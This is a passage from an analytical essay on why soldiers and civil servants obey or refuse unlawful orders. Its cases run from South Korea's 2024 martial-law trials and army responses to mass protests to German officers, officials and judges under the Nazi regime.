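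These cases are still under appeal. At the commanders' first appeal hearing, on the second anniversary of martial law, Yeo's lawyers said he was sorry he had not firmly refused the president and the minister, but that he had not hurried his men and that they had arrested nobody. Lee's lawyers asked for an acquittal. They said Yoon had been drunk and wearing shorts and slippers at one of the supposed planning dinners, so there could have been no plotting. The prosecutors want longer terms for all five, according to OhmyNews' *Insurrection Court, Two Years On* (2026). Yoon maintains that he meant only to warn the opposition. The High Court will rule on his appeal on 26 January 2027, and the special counsel has again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

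### How clear must the illegality be?

In November 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court held for the first time that the declaration of martial law was "inherently unconstitutional and unlawful", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* (2026). It also ruled that a person is guilty of insurrection only if he was at least willing to accept harm to the constitutional order, and that knowing such harm was possible is not enough. This standard helps subordinates more than planners. By early December, trial courts had acquitted 15 of the 56 people facing insurrection charges.

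Several of those acquitted were officers who had been told very little. OhmyNews' *What Happened After the Special Counsel's Total Defeat* describes the appeal of a convicted intelligence colonel. The colonel's lawyers pointed to two brigadier generals who had not known of the plan until the eve of martial law and could not have seen how their tasks fitted into it. They also cited the officer who led the advance party to the election commission, and said the court had accepted that he lacked the information to judge whether martial law was legal and that his own commander had given the order. The lawyers had an interest in reading these rulings broadly, but a planner can indeed divide a seizure into tasks that each look routine, so that only a few people at the top can see that it is illegal.

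Some tasks make it clearer than others that a soldier is taking part in an illegal seizure of power. The court thought that Moon must have known he was acting illegally, because he was sending his intelligence command to arrest election officials and it has no power to investigate civilians in peacetime. A soldier at a window of the Assembly needs no legal training to notice that he is breaking into a parliament. But a soldier ordered to guard a road, or to stand by with batons, cannot tell whether he is helping to seize power.

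South Korea's government wants a law that lets soldiers refuse unlawful orders. Article 25 of the statute on military service requires soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders. Under a bill that the defence ministry backed in November 2025, they would have to follow only "legitimate orders" and could refuse a "clearly unlawful" one without harm to their careers. The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry supports bill granting troops' right to refuse unlawful orders* reports that the ministry also wanted compulsory lessons on the constitution that include concrete examples of unlawful orders. The National Human Rights Commission, a state watchdog, said in April 2026 that soldiers already have no duty to obey illegal orders under Supreme Court precedent. As Oh reports in *Soldiers Should Be Able to Refuse Improper Orders*, the commission wanted the law to state this and officers to practise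 the procedure for refusing such orders from their first training.

Opposition lawmakers objected that soldiers could abuse the right and disrupt the chain of command. The right could also weaken civilian control. A colonel who may refuse whatever he thinks unconstitutional could use the same right against an elected government whose lawful policy he dislikes, and guardian interventions have begun with officers who had that sort of confidence in their own judgment. In February 2026 the ministry retreated, proposing only that soldiers could raise an objection when they disagreed about an order's legality. By June, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*, it was considering a procedure in which a soldier objects first, the order is assessed, and he may then refuse it in specified cases, such as an illegal declaration of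 martial law.

That compromise is sensible for most doubtful orders, but it would have been slow on 3 December, when Cho learned that lawmakers were to be dragged out only about twenty minutes before the vote. It also depends on who assesses the order. Grewal recommends something similar, with legal offices in defence ministries and ways for officers or parliaments to refer orders to judges, because officers can't be expected to rule on the constitution themselves. Seoul had lawyers in place, but prosecutors have since charged the ministry's chief legal officer with failing to give the minister the advice he needed, and the army's with setting out to join the martial law staff after the Assembly had voted to end martial law.

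Punishing soldiers after the fact also has drawbacks. An official on the first special counsel's team told Ha (2026, *Cho Sung-hyun Indicted Too*) that charging soldiers for failing to refuse judges them with hindsight, and that the team had to consider how an army works. Lawyers worry that Cho's indictment will make other officers who cooperated withdraw their testimony. An officer in a future crisis might also conclude that if he has obeyed for the first two hours, stopping will not save him from punishment. A law that counted a change of mind in an officer's favour, as the current law counts a confession, would give him a reason to stop.

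The most useful norm against a leader's seizure of power is therefore narrower than either plain obedience or a general duty to guard the constitution. Saied had the army on his side because it obeyed him. A duty to guard the constitution leaves each officer to decide when it is in danger, and Yoon, too, said that he was protecting the country from its enemies. Armies could teach officers a short list of things that soldiers do not do on anyone's orders, such as entering a parliament to stop a vote or detaining its members without a warrant. They could also teach officers to treat a ruling by the legislature or the highest court as binding when the president disputes it. Officers can apply these rules without deciding which party is right, and the rules do not permit them to remove a president they consider dangerous. The rules would not have helped soldiers whose orders mentioned only a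 road or a building, and a leader who had already captured the court and the legislature could exploit the rule that their decisions are binding.

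## When do security forces refuse to repress mass protest?

An order to clear a city square is harder for soldiers to judge than an order to empty a parliament, because governments may lawfully disperse some crowds and a few of the protesters may be throwing stones. But soldiers sent to a square are also more likely to know someone among the protesters than soldiers sent to a parliament are to know someone inside.

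Scholars disagree about why some armies fire on protesters and others refuse. Officers may hold a professional norm against using the army on citizens. Soldiers may share family ties, a religion or a home region with the protesters. The army may expect to do better or worse under a new government. A huge peaceful crowd may be harder to fire on than a small violent one. Commanders may also act on what they expect other commanders to do, as they do in a coup. These explanations often predict the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much the norm contributes.

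In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) reports their finding that mass uprisings were 60 per cent more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces defected. Some of this correlation probably arises because soldiers desert a government more readily when it is already losing.

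### Arab armies in 2011

Barany's *The Role of the Military* (2011) compares six Arab armies that faced uprisings that year. In Tunisia and Egypt the army let the ruler fall, in Libya and Yemen it split, and in Bahrain and Syria it attacked the protesters. Bahrain's army consisted of Sunni Muslims, some of them hired abroad, who were protecting a Sunni monarchy in a mostly Shia country. Syrian troops fired on peaceful marchers in Daraa in March 2011. Syria's senior officers came mainly from President Bashar al-Assad's Alawite minority. The army had also crushed an uprising in Hama in 1982, probably killing tens of thousands, so its commanders could expect little mercy from a new government.

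The police overshadowed Tunisia's apolitical army, whose officers despised the corruption around President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali. Many had trained in the United States, where some took courses on civil-military relations in a democracy. Their professional norms and their long-standing resentment both gave them reason not to shoot protesters. Ten years later the same army shut parliament for Kais Saied, so its restraint in 2011 is weak evidence of loyalty to the constitution.

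Barany writes that Ben Ali ordered the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, to support the police, and that Ammar refused and put his men between the police and the crowds. The story made Ammar the most popular man in Tunisia. Others have since disputed it, and some hold that Ben Ali never ordered the army to fire. If they are right, the soldiers held back without disobeying an order.

Egypt's generals had much more to lose, since they ran businesses and received $1.3 billion a year in American aid. They hedged for two and a half weeks before pushing President Hosni Mubarak out, and some units detained and abused protesters during that time. In 2013, after overthrowing his elected successor, the same army chose repression. Its oath and academies are unlikely to have changed much by then, but it now faced different protesters, who wanted to bring back a president it had removed.

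In a later paper, *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, Barany (2013) ranked an army's internal cohesion first among the influences on its decision. He also thinks conscripts are much less likely than volunteers to use violence against a crowd. In his list of twenty-first-century revolts, the seven that succeeded faced conscript armies and the four that failed faced professional ones. The pattern is less consistent than it looks, because Syria, which conscripted its soldiers, is not on the list, and Iran, which he counts among the professional armies, also uses conscripts.

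Conscription may also make repression less likely by drawing larger crowds, which an army may be more reluctant to repress. In an online experiment during Algeria's 2019 protests, reported in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, Matthew Cebul and Sharan Grewal reminded some Algerians that their army was largely conscripted. Those people expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest.

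### Asking soldiers in Algeria

Algeria's Hirak protests against a fifth term for President Abdelaziz Bouteflika began in February 2019. The army had killed hundreds of people during protests and riots in 1988. This time the chief of staff called for Bouteflika's removal under the constitution's article on incapacity, and Bouteflika resigned. The protests continued for another year without soldiers firing on protesters.

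Grewal used Facebook advertisements to survey soldiers while this was happening. Of the 18,744 people who completed the questionnaire, 3,993 said they had military experience. He removed those who did not know that a sergeant outranks a corporal, gave inconsistent answers or did not state a rank. That left 2,235 people, about two-thirds of whom were no longer serving. Of these 2,235, 73.5 per cent thought the military would refuse an order to repress the protesters, and 10.5 per cent thought it would agree.

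The question was about "the military" because soldiers might not admit what they themselves would do, and because what each soldier does depends partly on what he expects the others to do. In an experiment with 1,659 of the respondents, Grewal showed some of them a short factual reminder before asking the question. The last two rows of the table are correlations, not experimental results.

| Reminder or belief | Change in expected restraint |
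|---|---|
| Protesters chant that the army and the people are brothers | Up about 10 points among conscripts, down about 8 among volunteers |
| The opposition wants democratic control of the armed forces | Down, but only among officers |
| Russia, the main arms supplier, backs the government | Down about 7 points |
| The United Nations backs the protesters | None |
| Belief that the protests are entirely nonviolent | Up about 10 points, and about 35 among senior officers |
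| Opposition to the army's coup of 1992 | Up about 5 points |

The figure for senior officers is the most striking and probably the least reliable. The survey included only 70 of them. About 85 per cent of all respondents thought the protests were wholly peaceful, so if senior officers were typical, the 35-point difference depends on the answers of about ten men who disagreed.

These results give little support to the idea that professional norms restrained the army. Officers expected more repression when they read that the opposition wanted civilian control, which a professional ethos is supposed to teach. The 72 respondents who had trained in the West also expected more repression. Brookings' *Algeria's Uprising* (2019), based on answers from 1,700 military personnel, found that soldiers and junior officers largely shared the protesters' demands, while senior officers were more resistant.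 But respondents volunteered for these surveys, and nobody in Algeria had to act on an order to shoot.

### Repression as a coordination game

Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu's *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* uses a formal model to show that once a protest is strong enough to threaten the government, repression can become a coordination game among the soldiers and police who have to carry it out. A soldier who refuses to fire while his comrades obey may be the next to be shot, as Lupu points out in *Following orders*, his plain-language account of the argument for OpenGlobalRights. If he fires while the others refuse, the government may fall and its successor may put him on trial.

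A larger crowd can lead a commander to refuse orders he would otherwise obey. Suppose that a government has ten units, and that one commander expects four of the other nine to obey. If dispersing the crowd takes two units, the government will survive whatever he does, so he is better off obeying. If it takes eight, the government will fall even if he obeys, so he is better off refusing. Facing the larger crowd, he would obey only if he expected at least seven of the others to do so. Universal obedience and universal refusal are both stable in that case, so the same army could end up with either.

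Soldiers ordered to repress a protest, like officers in a coup, may refuse because they expect their comrades to refuse. Lupu therefore concludes that human rights groups should publicise disobedience in the security forces. Rulers understand this too. Lupu gives the example of Assad, who housed officers in a separate complex outside Damascus, making it harder for outside messages to reach them. The model predicts that these expectations have the greatest potential to restrain repression in regimes between democracy and dictatorship. This is a theoretical argument rather than an empirical test, but it fits the events in Beijing in 1989 well.

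### Beijing and Leipzig, 1989

On 18 May 1989, with students occupying Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, refused to lead troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. His superiors had ordered him, at the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region, to send in 15,000 armed men and at least 200 armoured vehicles.

A six-hour video of the general's court-martial appeared on YouTube in 2025. According to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025), the historian Wu Renhua checked its details and judged it genuine, and two other historians of the protests saw no reason to doubt it. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990.

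In the English transcript, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu tells the judges that he considered the protests a mass political movement that called for a political solution. He said that if force was necessary, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. Unlike in battle, good and bad people were mixed together, and he feared a large-scale bloody conflict. He had also suggested that the party leadership, the government and perhaps the National People's Congress, China's legislature, discuss the matter. The prosecutors claimed that he had called it improper to issue such an order in the party's name, but he denied saying so. He objected mostly because, as an experienced commander, he thought the operation would end badly, though he also had some concern about who had authorised it.

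Xu's refusal was limited. Under pressure he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, adding that he would not command. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order and that only he was unwilling. The next day he agreed to stay with his troops if they went in, but his superiors had already decided to cut him off from them. The 38th Army went into Beijing in early June under a new commander, and on the way it shot bystanders and people who resisted. Xu went to prison for five years.

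Wu thinks the leadership may have summoned the generals one by one to stop them from sharing their doubts, and the trial shows that it gave the orders orally. In Dragu and Lupu's terms, no commander could learn how many others were reluctant. News of Xu's refusal got out, and prosecutors read foreign press reports to the court and described leaflets from the square that called him a hero of democracy. But the other commanders could not learn from a leaflet about one general what their colleagues would do.

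Grewal cites research that attributes the troops' initial restraint to the protesters' peaceful conduct, and the massacre to their turn to violence. Crowds did stop the troops in May without a massacre. But according to the transcript, the leadership told Xu on 18 May to bring ammunition and heavy machine guns, more than two weeks before the killing. The crowd's conduct may have influenced the soldiers without changing the leaders' minds.

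East Germany's leaders publicly endorsed China's violent suppression of protests in June 1989. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, while thousands of police, soldiers and members of the party's factory militia stood ready. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other citizens in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers carried across the city centre. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party chief, telephoned Berlin for instructions and was told to wait for a call back. As the crowd approached, he ordered the forces to act only in self-defence. Berlin approved the order after most of the marchers had passed.

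The men in Leipzig were never ordered to fire, so we can't know whether they would have. Hackenberg had minutes to decide, faced a larger crowd than the authorities had expected, and had no clear backing from above. China's leaders, by contrast, had two weeks after their first attempt to suppress the protests failed, and used them to bring in more troops.

### Bangladesh in 2024 and Iran in 2026

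In the summer of 2024, Bangladeshi students protested against reserved quotas for government jobs. Police and paramilitary forces killed up to 1,400 people, according to a later estimate by the UN human rights office. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) explains that researchers use the term "backfire" when violence of this kind strengthens a movement and reduces support for the government. By August, the protesters wanted Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina to resign.

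Soldiers had been enforcing a curfew since 20 July. At the beginning of August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his officers, many of whom did not want their troops to fire on civilians. He then let Hasina know that the army would not shoot to enforce the curfew, and on 5 August she fled to India. She had some reason to expect his loyalty, since he was related to her by marriage and had been in the post for only six weeks. The army also had its own interests to protect. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, later said his office had warned the army that joining the crackdown could end its role in UN peacekeeping, which brings its soldiers money and prestige. The army said it knew of no such warning.

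Iran's security forces obeyed orders to repress mass protests in January 2026. The protests had begun over the collapse of the currency, spread across the country and turned against the Islamic Republic. On 8 and 9 January, with the internet cut off, security forces shot into crowds in many cities. The government later acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted far more. The Revolutionary Guards, the police and the Basij, a volunteer militia, carried out much of the repression, so the government did not have to test whether the regular army's conscripts would obey. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) cites studies that trace obedience to the kind of people who choose such work, their training, the cohesion of their group and their personal gain. Members of the Guards and the Basij also had good reason to fear what would happen to them if the Islamic Republic fell.

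### Refusals that a ruler could not get round

Xu commanded one of China's best armies, and his refusal delayed the government by a few days at most. In Yemen, General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar and about a dozen other generals changed sides in March 2011, after security forces had killed 52 protesters. Their defection split the army but did not remove President Ali Abdullah Saleh, who still had the Republican Guard, commanded by his son, and other well-equipped units. In Libya, the garrisons around Benghazi and Tobruk defected almost entirely, and a civil war followed.

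The rulers of Egypt and Bangladesh fell within days of losing the high command's support. In both countries the refusal came from the top of the army, so no officer above them could pass the order to someone more willing. Another general might have replaced Waker, but Hasina had less than a day to find one, and his officers had already voiced their objections. The number of refusals mattered less than whether the ruler had another force and enough time to use it. The soldiers who moved slowly in Seoul in 2024 also needed to delay for only a few hours.

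Lower ranks seldom decided the outcome by refusing orders. In Syria, some conscripts deserted, but the core of the army stayed loyal and Assad remained in power until December 2024. Lower ranks did, however, influence generals who were unsure of being obeyed. Barany thinks that many Egyptian officers and soldiers would probably have refused to shoot even if their generals had been willing to order it. A norm against shooting protesters among captains and privates can therefore prevent a massacre without anyone disobeying, if their commanders know about it before deciding whether to give the order.

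Officers find it difficult to organise a collective refusal, because one who sounds out his colleagues about refusing an order is doing much the same thing as a coup plotter. Xu's lawyer asked for leniency, arguing that he had only declined to act and had not incited anyone to rebel. But because Xu had not enlisted other officers, he was easy to replace.

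## Why did professionals who thought themselves neutral serve the Nazi regime?

The Reichswehr, the army of Germany's Weimar Republic, taught its soldiers to stand above party politics. According to the online source collection German History in Documents and Images, soldiers could not vote, and the army kept its distance from the domestic conflicts of the 1920s. Soldiers also swore loyalty to the constitution of 1919. Adolf Hitler nevertheless turned the republic into a dictatorship, with the army's help, within about eighteen months of becoming chancellor in January 1933.

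### An army above parties

Weimar's politicians chose the oath partly because they distrusted the army, whose conservative leaders largely opposed the republic. Until 1918 soldiers had sworn to the Kaiser, and many career soldiers found it disconcerting to swear to a constitution, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Military Oaths*. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army from 1920 to 1926, taught officers to serve the state, which he regarded as permanent, unlike any constitution. Finer later warned about this attitude. Under it, officers who stood above parties did not have to prefer the parties defending the republic to those trying to destroy it.

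In March 1920 rebel troops marched into Berlin to make Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, head of government. Seeckt and most of the other senior commanders would not send soldiers against them. Senior civil servants refused to work with Kapp. O'Byrne's *‘Self-Coordination’ and Its Origins* (2022) argues that they in effect saved the republic, even though Kapp promised the kind of authoritarian monarchy most of them apparently wanted. A general strike also helped defeat him within days.

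President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor under the constitution, so officials and officers had no other government to obey. Officers stayed out of political parties but still cared about what the parties wanted, and many liked Hitler's programme. The Reichswehr's leaders had resisted every attempt to democratise the army, and Hitler promised to end the Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers.

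### The oath of August 1934

In December 1933 the government replaced the soldiers' oath to the constitution with one to the people and the fatherland. A law passed on 1 August 1934 merged Hindenburg's office with Hitler's. Hindenburg died the next day, and on the day of his death the defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg, had soldiers swear "unconditional obedience" to Adolf Hitler by name. The law requiring this oath came only on 20 August. It also required serving officials to swear loyalty to Hitler without delay.

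The army's leaders proposed the oath, and Hitler wrote to thank Blomberg for it, though many generals claimed after the war that it had been Hitler's idea. Historians usually credit the wording to General Walter von Reichenau, Blomberg's closest aide. The two men were worried about the SA, the party's militia, whose leader Ernst Röhm wanted it to absorb the army. Hitler had Röhm killed in a purge that began on 30 June 1934. The killers also murdered two generals, and the army did not protest. Blomberg and Reichenau apparently hoped that a personal bond would commit Hitler to the army as much as the army to him, and so keep its rivals in check. The Holocaust Museum adds that the generals wanted to win Hitler's favour and shared his aims.

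This bargain lasted less than four years. Early in 1938 Hitler used a scandal about Blomberg's marriage, and a false accusation of homosexuality against the army's commander, Werner von Fritsch, to remove both men. He had found them too hesitant about preparing for war. He then took direct command of the armed forces.

### Officers who broke the oath and officers who cited it

General Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's general staff, tried to stop Hitler from attacking Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1938. He argued mainly that Britain and France would intervene and Germany would lose, but he also wrote that a soldier's obedience ends where his knowledge, conscience and responsibility forbid him to carry out an order. He wanted the senior generals to resign together. Fritsch's successor, Walther von Brauchitsch, let them hear Beck's arguments in early August but would not lead a mass resignation.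 Beck resigned alone and, like Xu in Beijing, was easy to replace. He agreed to keep his resignation secret during the crisis, so most officers could not learn from it that anyone had refused.

Beck later joined the conspirators who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944. Some of them had struggled for years over breaking their oath, and justified it by saying that Hitler had betrayed the nation first. The oath named Hitler personally, so his death would release every soldier from it at once. This was one reason the plotters thought they had to kill him rather than arrest him. When he survived Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb, officers who had been waiting for news could say that they were still bound.

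Other officers said that the oath had prevented them from resisting at all. According to the Holocaust Museum, some were sincere and others said it because it was convenient. An officer aged fifty in 1934 had probably sworn successive oaths to the Kaiser, the constitution, the fatherland and Hitler, so he knew that oaths could be replaced. However, the Kaiser had released him from the first and the government had replaced the second and third, while only Hitler could release him from the fourth. Still, many officers who later called their oath to Hitler sacred had given up their oath to the constitution with little sign of distress. Hitler also gave his most senior commanders large tax-free payments, and they rarely mentioned this money when they explained their sense of honour.

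### The officials who stayed

The Nazis purged the civil service in the name of professionalism. Opponents of the republic had long complained that its parties rewarded their supporters with government jobs. The Nazis presented the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, of 7 April 1933, as the remedy. It removed officials who were "not of Aryan descent" and let ministers dismiss those whose political past cast doubt on their support for the new state. Ministers could also retire others to simplify the administration. At Hindenburg's insistence, the law temporarily exempted Jewish officials who had been in the civil service since before August 1914, had fought at the front or had lost a father or son in the First World War.

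Most officials kept their jobs. The government removed 420 of the 6,560 judges, prosecutors and ministry officials in the justice administration of Prussia, the largest German state, or about 6 per cent, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*. It removed 128 as Jews, 100 as politically unreliable and 192 to save money. Officials who lost their posts could not appeal, and those dismissed for descent or politics with less than ten years' service received no pension, according to the text in German History in Documents and Images' *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*.

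O'Byrne follows two of the officials who stayed. Franz Schlegelberger, the state secretary in the justice ministry, objected in early March 1933 when Hitler wanted to execute Marinus van der Lubbe for burning down the Reichstag, the parliament building. The law in force at the time of the fire punished arson only with prison, and Schlegelberger told Hitler that a civilised state did not punish people retroactively. Yet on 24 March he presented the cabinet with a draft law that allowed retroactive punishment. Johannes Krohn of the labour ministry drafted rules for purging works councils, the elected bodies that represented employees. SA gangs were already throwing out council members, and Krohn wanted the state, preferably his ministry, to run the purge instead.

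O'Byrne argues that ministries reward their members with salary, status and interesting work for doing whatever keeps the ministry going, whether or not they believe in it. Many historians explain the officials' service to the Nazis by their conservative or Nazi sympathies. O'Byrne thinks this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same civil service had helped to dismantle the monarchy in 1918 and 1919. Theodor Lewald, an official in the Kaiser's interior office, drafted the reforms that put the army under civilian control, and then worked on the republic's constitution. Krohn said after the war that the change of 1933 "resembled the numerous changes of government I had experienced directly".

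This explains well why officials stayed, but less well why some did more than they had to. On 21 March, Schlegelberger presented a decree against criticism of the government and another creating special courts, though he could have kept his post without doing so. Officials in 1918 also faced a lost war and a possible civil war, which gave them reasons to cooperate with democrats that did not apply in 1933.

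### Were judges defenceless?

In 1946 Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former justice minister who had lost his professorship in 1933, proposed an explanation for the judges' conduct. Legal positivism holds that a rule is valid law if the proper authority enacted it in the proper way, whatever its moral content. Radbruch argued that positivism had taught German lawyers that "a law is a law", which left them defenceless against criminal statutes. He proposed that judges should normally apply even unjust laws, but not intolerably unjust ones. He also held that a statute that does not even aim at justice and deliberately denies equality is not law at all.

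Later historians and lawyers, among them Ingo Müller in *Hitler's Justice*, have mostly blamed the judges' politics instead. Weimar judges had not treated all laws and defendants alike. The statistician Emil Gumbel counted 354 political murders by the right between 1919 and 1922, of which 326 went unpunished, and 22 by the left, of which 4 went unpunished. After 1933 Nazi lawyers attacked positivism and told judges to read old statutes in the spirit of the new regime. A 1935 law let courts punish acts that no statute prohibited if "healthy popular feeling" demanded it. A strict positivist would have obstructed the regime, as Schlegelberger briefly did in March 1933. But once the cabinet could make its own laws, he provided the missing statute, so Radbruch was right about how one kind of lawyer could justify his service to himself.

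Studies of the People's Court, which the regime set up in 1934 to try political crimes, show that its judges did more than apply statutes. *Sentencing, Judicial Discretion, and Political Prisoners in Pre-War Nazi Germany* (Geerling, Magee and Smyth, 2016) found that judges had real discretion in treason cases even before the war, and that some were relatively lenient. *Hitler's Judges* (Geerling, Magee and colleagues, 2018) found that judges more committed to the Nazi Party were more likely to pass death sentences on members of organised opposition groups and people accused of violent resistance. Early party members were 34.8 percentage points more likely than other judges to sentence defendants with some Jewish ancestry to death, and 42.3 points more likely to do so with foreigners, according to the Economic History Society's *Judges and the death penalty in Nazi Germany* (2018).

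*Legally Irrelevant Factors in Judicial Decision-making* (Geerling, Magee and colleagues, 2017), another study by the same team, covers about 2,500 defendants and finds that death sentences became more likely when more German soldiers were dying at the front. Experienced judges were less affected. The statutes did not change with the casualty figures, so something other than the statutes was influencing the judges. However, the regime created this court for political trials, so its judges can't be taken as representative of the thousands who heard ordinary cases.

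Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg an der Havel who oversaw people under legal guardianship, is the best-known of those who refused. In 1940 he noticed that his disabled wards were dying after the authorities moved them, and concluded that the state was killing them. He protested to the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, made an accusation of murder against the official in charge, and forbade hospitals to hand over his wards without his consent. Gürtner showed him a letter from Hitler authorising the killings and told him that a judge who did not accept the Führer's will as a source of law could not remain a judge. Kreyssig would not withdraw his orders and had to retire, but he kept his pension and his freedom.

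### Ordinary law beside arbitrary power

Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish labour lawyer, went on practising in Berlin until 1938 because the Nazis at first exempted First World War veterans from their purge of Jewish lawyers. In *The Dual State* (1941), he describes two systems side by side. In the "normative state", courts and offices applied statutes to contracts, property, taxes and most crimes, much as before. In the "prerogative state", the party and the political police did whatever they thought politically necessary, and no court could stop them. The political authorities decided which system a case belonged to. The Gestapo, the secret police, might take a man to a concentration camp as he left the court that had acquitted him.

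Most judges and officials worked mostly in the normative state. A judge who spent his day on unpaid rents and stolen bicycles could feel that he was upholding the law, and in those cases he often was. But his work also kept the economy running and made the regime look lawful. The regime left this arrangement largely in place for years. Then, in October 1942, a new justice minister, Otto Thierack, began sending judges regular letters on how to decide cases, starting with the death penalty, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *First Letter to All Judges*.

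### Loyalty tests in Italy, France and Norway

Rulers elsewhere also tested the loyalty of professionals, with very different results.

| Test | People facing it | Refusals | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian professors' oath to the king and the Fascist regime, 1931 | About 1,200 | About 12 | They lost their chairs |
| Oath to Marshal Pétain at the Seine tribunal in Paris, 1941 | 212 judges and prosecutors | 1 | Dismissal, arrest and internment |
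| Norwegian Supreme Court's conflict with the German occupiers, 1940 | The whole court, normally 18 judges | All resigned | A replacement court within nine days |

Many Italian professors who disliked Fascism took the oath. The philosopher Benedetto Croce and the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti both advised opponents to swear so that they could keep teaching and influencing students. French judges in the Resistance reasoned similarly. *Emile Borel's difficult days in 1941* (2008) recounts that Pétain's Vichy government had already given itself the power to remove civil servants without cause and forbidden the state to employ Jews. Max Gibert, one of the judges, wrote in his memoirs that refusing would have exposed the regime's opponents and let Vichy replace them with more reliable men. He murmured the oath when the clerk called his name. René Parodi, a prosecutor who swore that day, died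 in a German-run prison five months later without betraying anyone.

Only Paul Didier refused. He had told nobody beforehand, not even his wife, according to *Paul Didier, le juge qui a dit publiquement non à Pétain* (Jean, 2022). Jean finds that Didier's refusal took his colleagues in the Resistance completely by surprise, although people claimed after the war that the Resistance had chosen him to refuse on behalf of the others. Vichy had already demoted Didier from a senior ministry post where he managed naturalisations, so he had less of a career to protect and some reason to act out of resentment as well as principle.

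The Norwegian judges acted together over a question of law, though they had been accommodating earlier. In April 1940 the court appointed a council to run the occupied areas, with the Germans' agreement. That autumn the Nazi-backed justice ministry claimed control over judicial appointments and lowered the retirement age for officials, which the court considered illegal. Graver's *Sacrificing the Pig in the Temple* explains that the judges finally resigned over whether they could review the occupiers' legislation. The regulation at issue, on lay judges, gave the authorities a way to manipulate the courts. The judges resigned on 12 December, three weeks after a large majority of teachers had refused to sign a loyalty declaration, according to WWII Norge's *November 1940*.

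The Norwegian judges were few and used to deciding cases together, which probably made it easier for them to refuse as a group. The Paris judges had to answer one by one when the clerk called their names, and a judge who wanted to refuse could not know whether anyone would join him. The Norwegians also faced a foreign occupier and had a lawful government in exile. The fact that more of them refused therefore does not show that they were more principled than the French.

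The effect of the resignation is less clear. Graver's chapter in Venema (2022), *Supreme Courts Under Nazi Occupation*, finds that the regime struggled to fill the court, and only nine judges remained at the end of the war. The new judges declared that they could not review the occupiers' decrees, and in 1942 they gave the Norwegian Nazi leader, Vidkun Quisling, a legal opinion that allowed him to form a government. But litigants brought roughly as many cases as before, often with the same lawyers, and the court sometimes treated Jewish defendants leniently against the prosecutor's wishes. Graver speculates that if the old judges had stayed, they would have had to give way on judicial review and would then have behaved much like their successors. Even if he is right, their staying would have given the occupiers the authority of Norway's lawful court.

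### Agreement, careers, fear and neutrality

Agreement with Nazi aims probably explains more in the army and the courts than among officials as a whole. Most civil servants in 1933 were conservative, nationalist and authoritarian, and shared the Nazis' anti-communism, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Role of Civil Servants*. These sympathies had already affected their work. Some autocratic law enforcement officials left over from the empire had ignored or even helped anti-democratic movements, and Bondeli's *Cursed Inheritance* finds that removing such officials made Weimar democracy more stable, and that the effect grew over the years. But officials had refused to serve Kapp, though many shared his aims, so agreement alone did not decide whom they obeyed.

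Career interest helps explain why professionals who disagreed with the Nazis still served them. Rearmament gave officers quick promotion after years in a small army. The state also gave its supporters jobs. *Voting behavior and public employment in Nazi Germany* (2018) finds that public employment grew by about 2.5 per cent more for each extra percentage point of a city's Nazi vote. Marginal Revolution's *The 'Ordinary Men' of the Nazi Party* (2026) reports a working paper by Bosshart, Deter and colleagues, who find that when someone joined the party early, others from the same workplace or family followed. This could reflect ambition, persuasion or pressure from colleagues.

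Fear mattered less for senior professionals than many of them later claimed, though nobody in 1933 could ignore the arrests of Communists and Social Democrats. Kreyssig's punishment was early retirement. Conscripts who refused to serve faced far worse after 1935, and military courts had at least 250 Jehovah's Witnesses executed for refusing the oath and military service. Gradual change also made compliance easier, because an official who had drafted one retroactive law would find it awkward to object to the next. But some professionals complied quickly. Schlegelberger changed his position in less than three weeks, and Blomberg replaced the oath in a day.

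Neutrality gave all these people a respectable reason to do nothing. An officer who left politics to politicians and an official who served every lawful government could obey Hitler without deciding that he was right. Neutrality probably caused little of the enthusiasm for the regime, but it gave people who had doubts less reason to refuse.

### Oaths that a ruler can rewrite

An oath to a constitution gives little protection if the people it is meant to restrain can rewrite the oath and order everyone to swear again. The German army's own leaders did this without waiting for a law. Keeping the old wording would not have been enough either. The regime never formally repealed the constitution that soldiers had sworn to defend, but the Enabling Act of March 1933 let the cabinet make laws that departed from it.

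An oath to a ruler is also hardest on people who take promises seriously, because they must either leave or feel bound by what they have said. An opportunist can swear to anything, and a resister like Gibert can swear falsely with a clear conscience. A mass ceremony adds to the pressure by showing everyone that the others have complied. The judges in Paris heard more than two hundred colleagues promise loyalty to Pétain, and could not tell which of them were lying.

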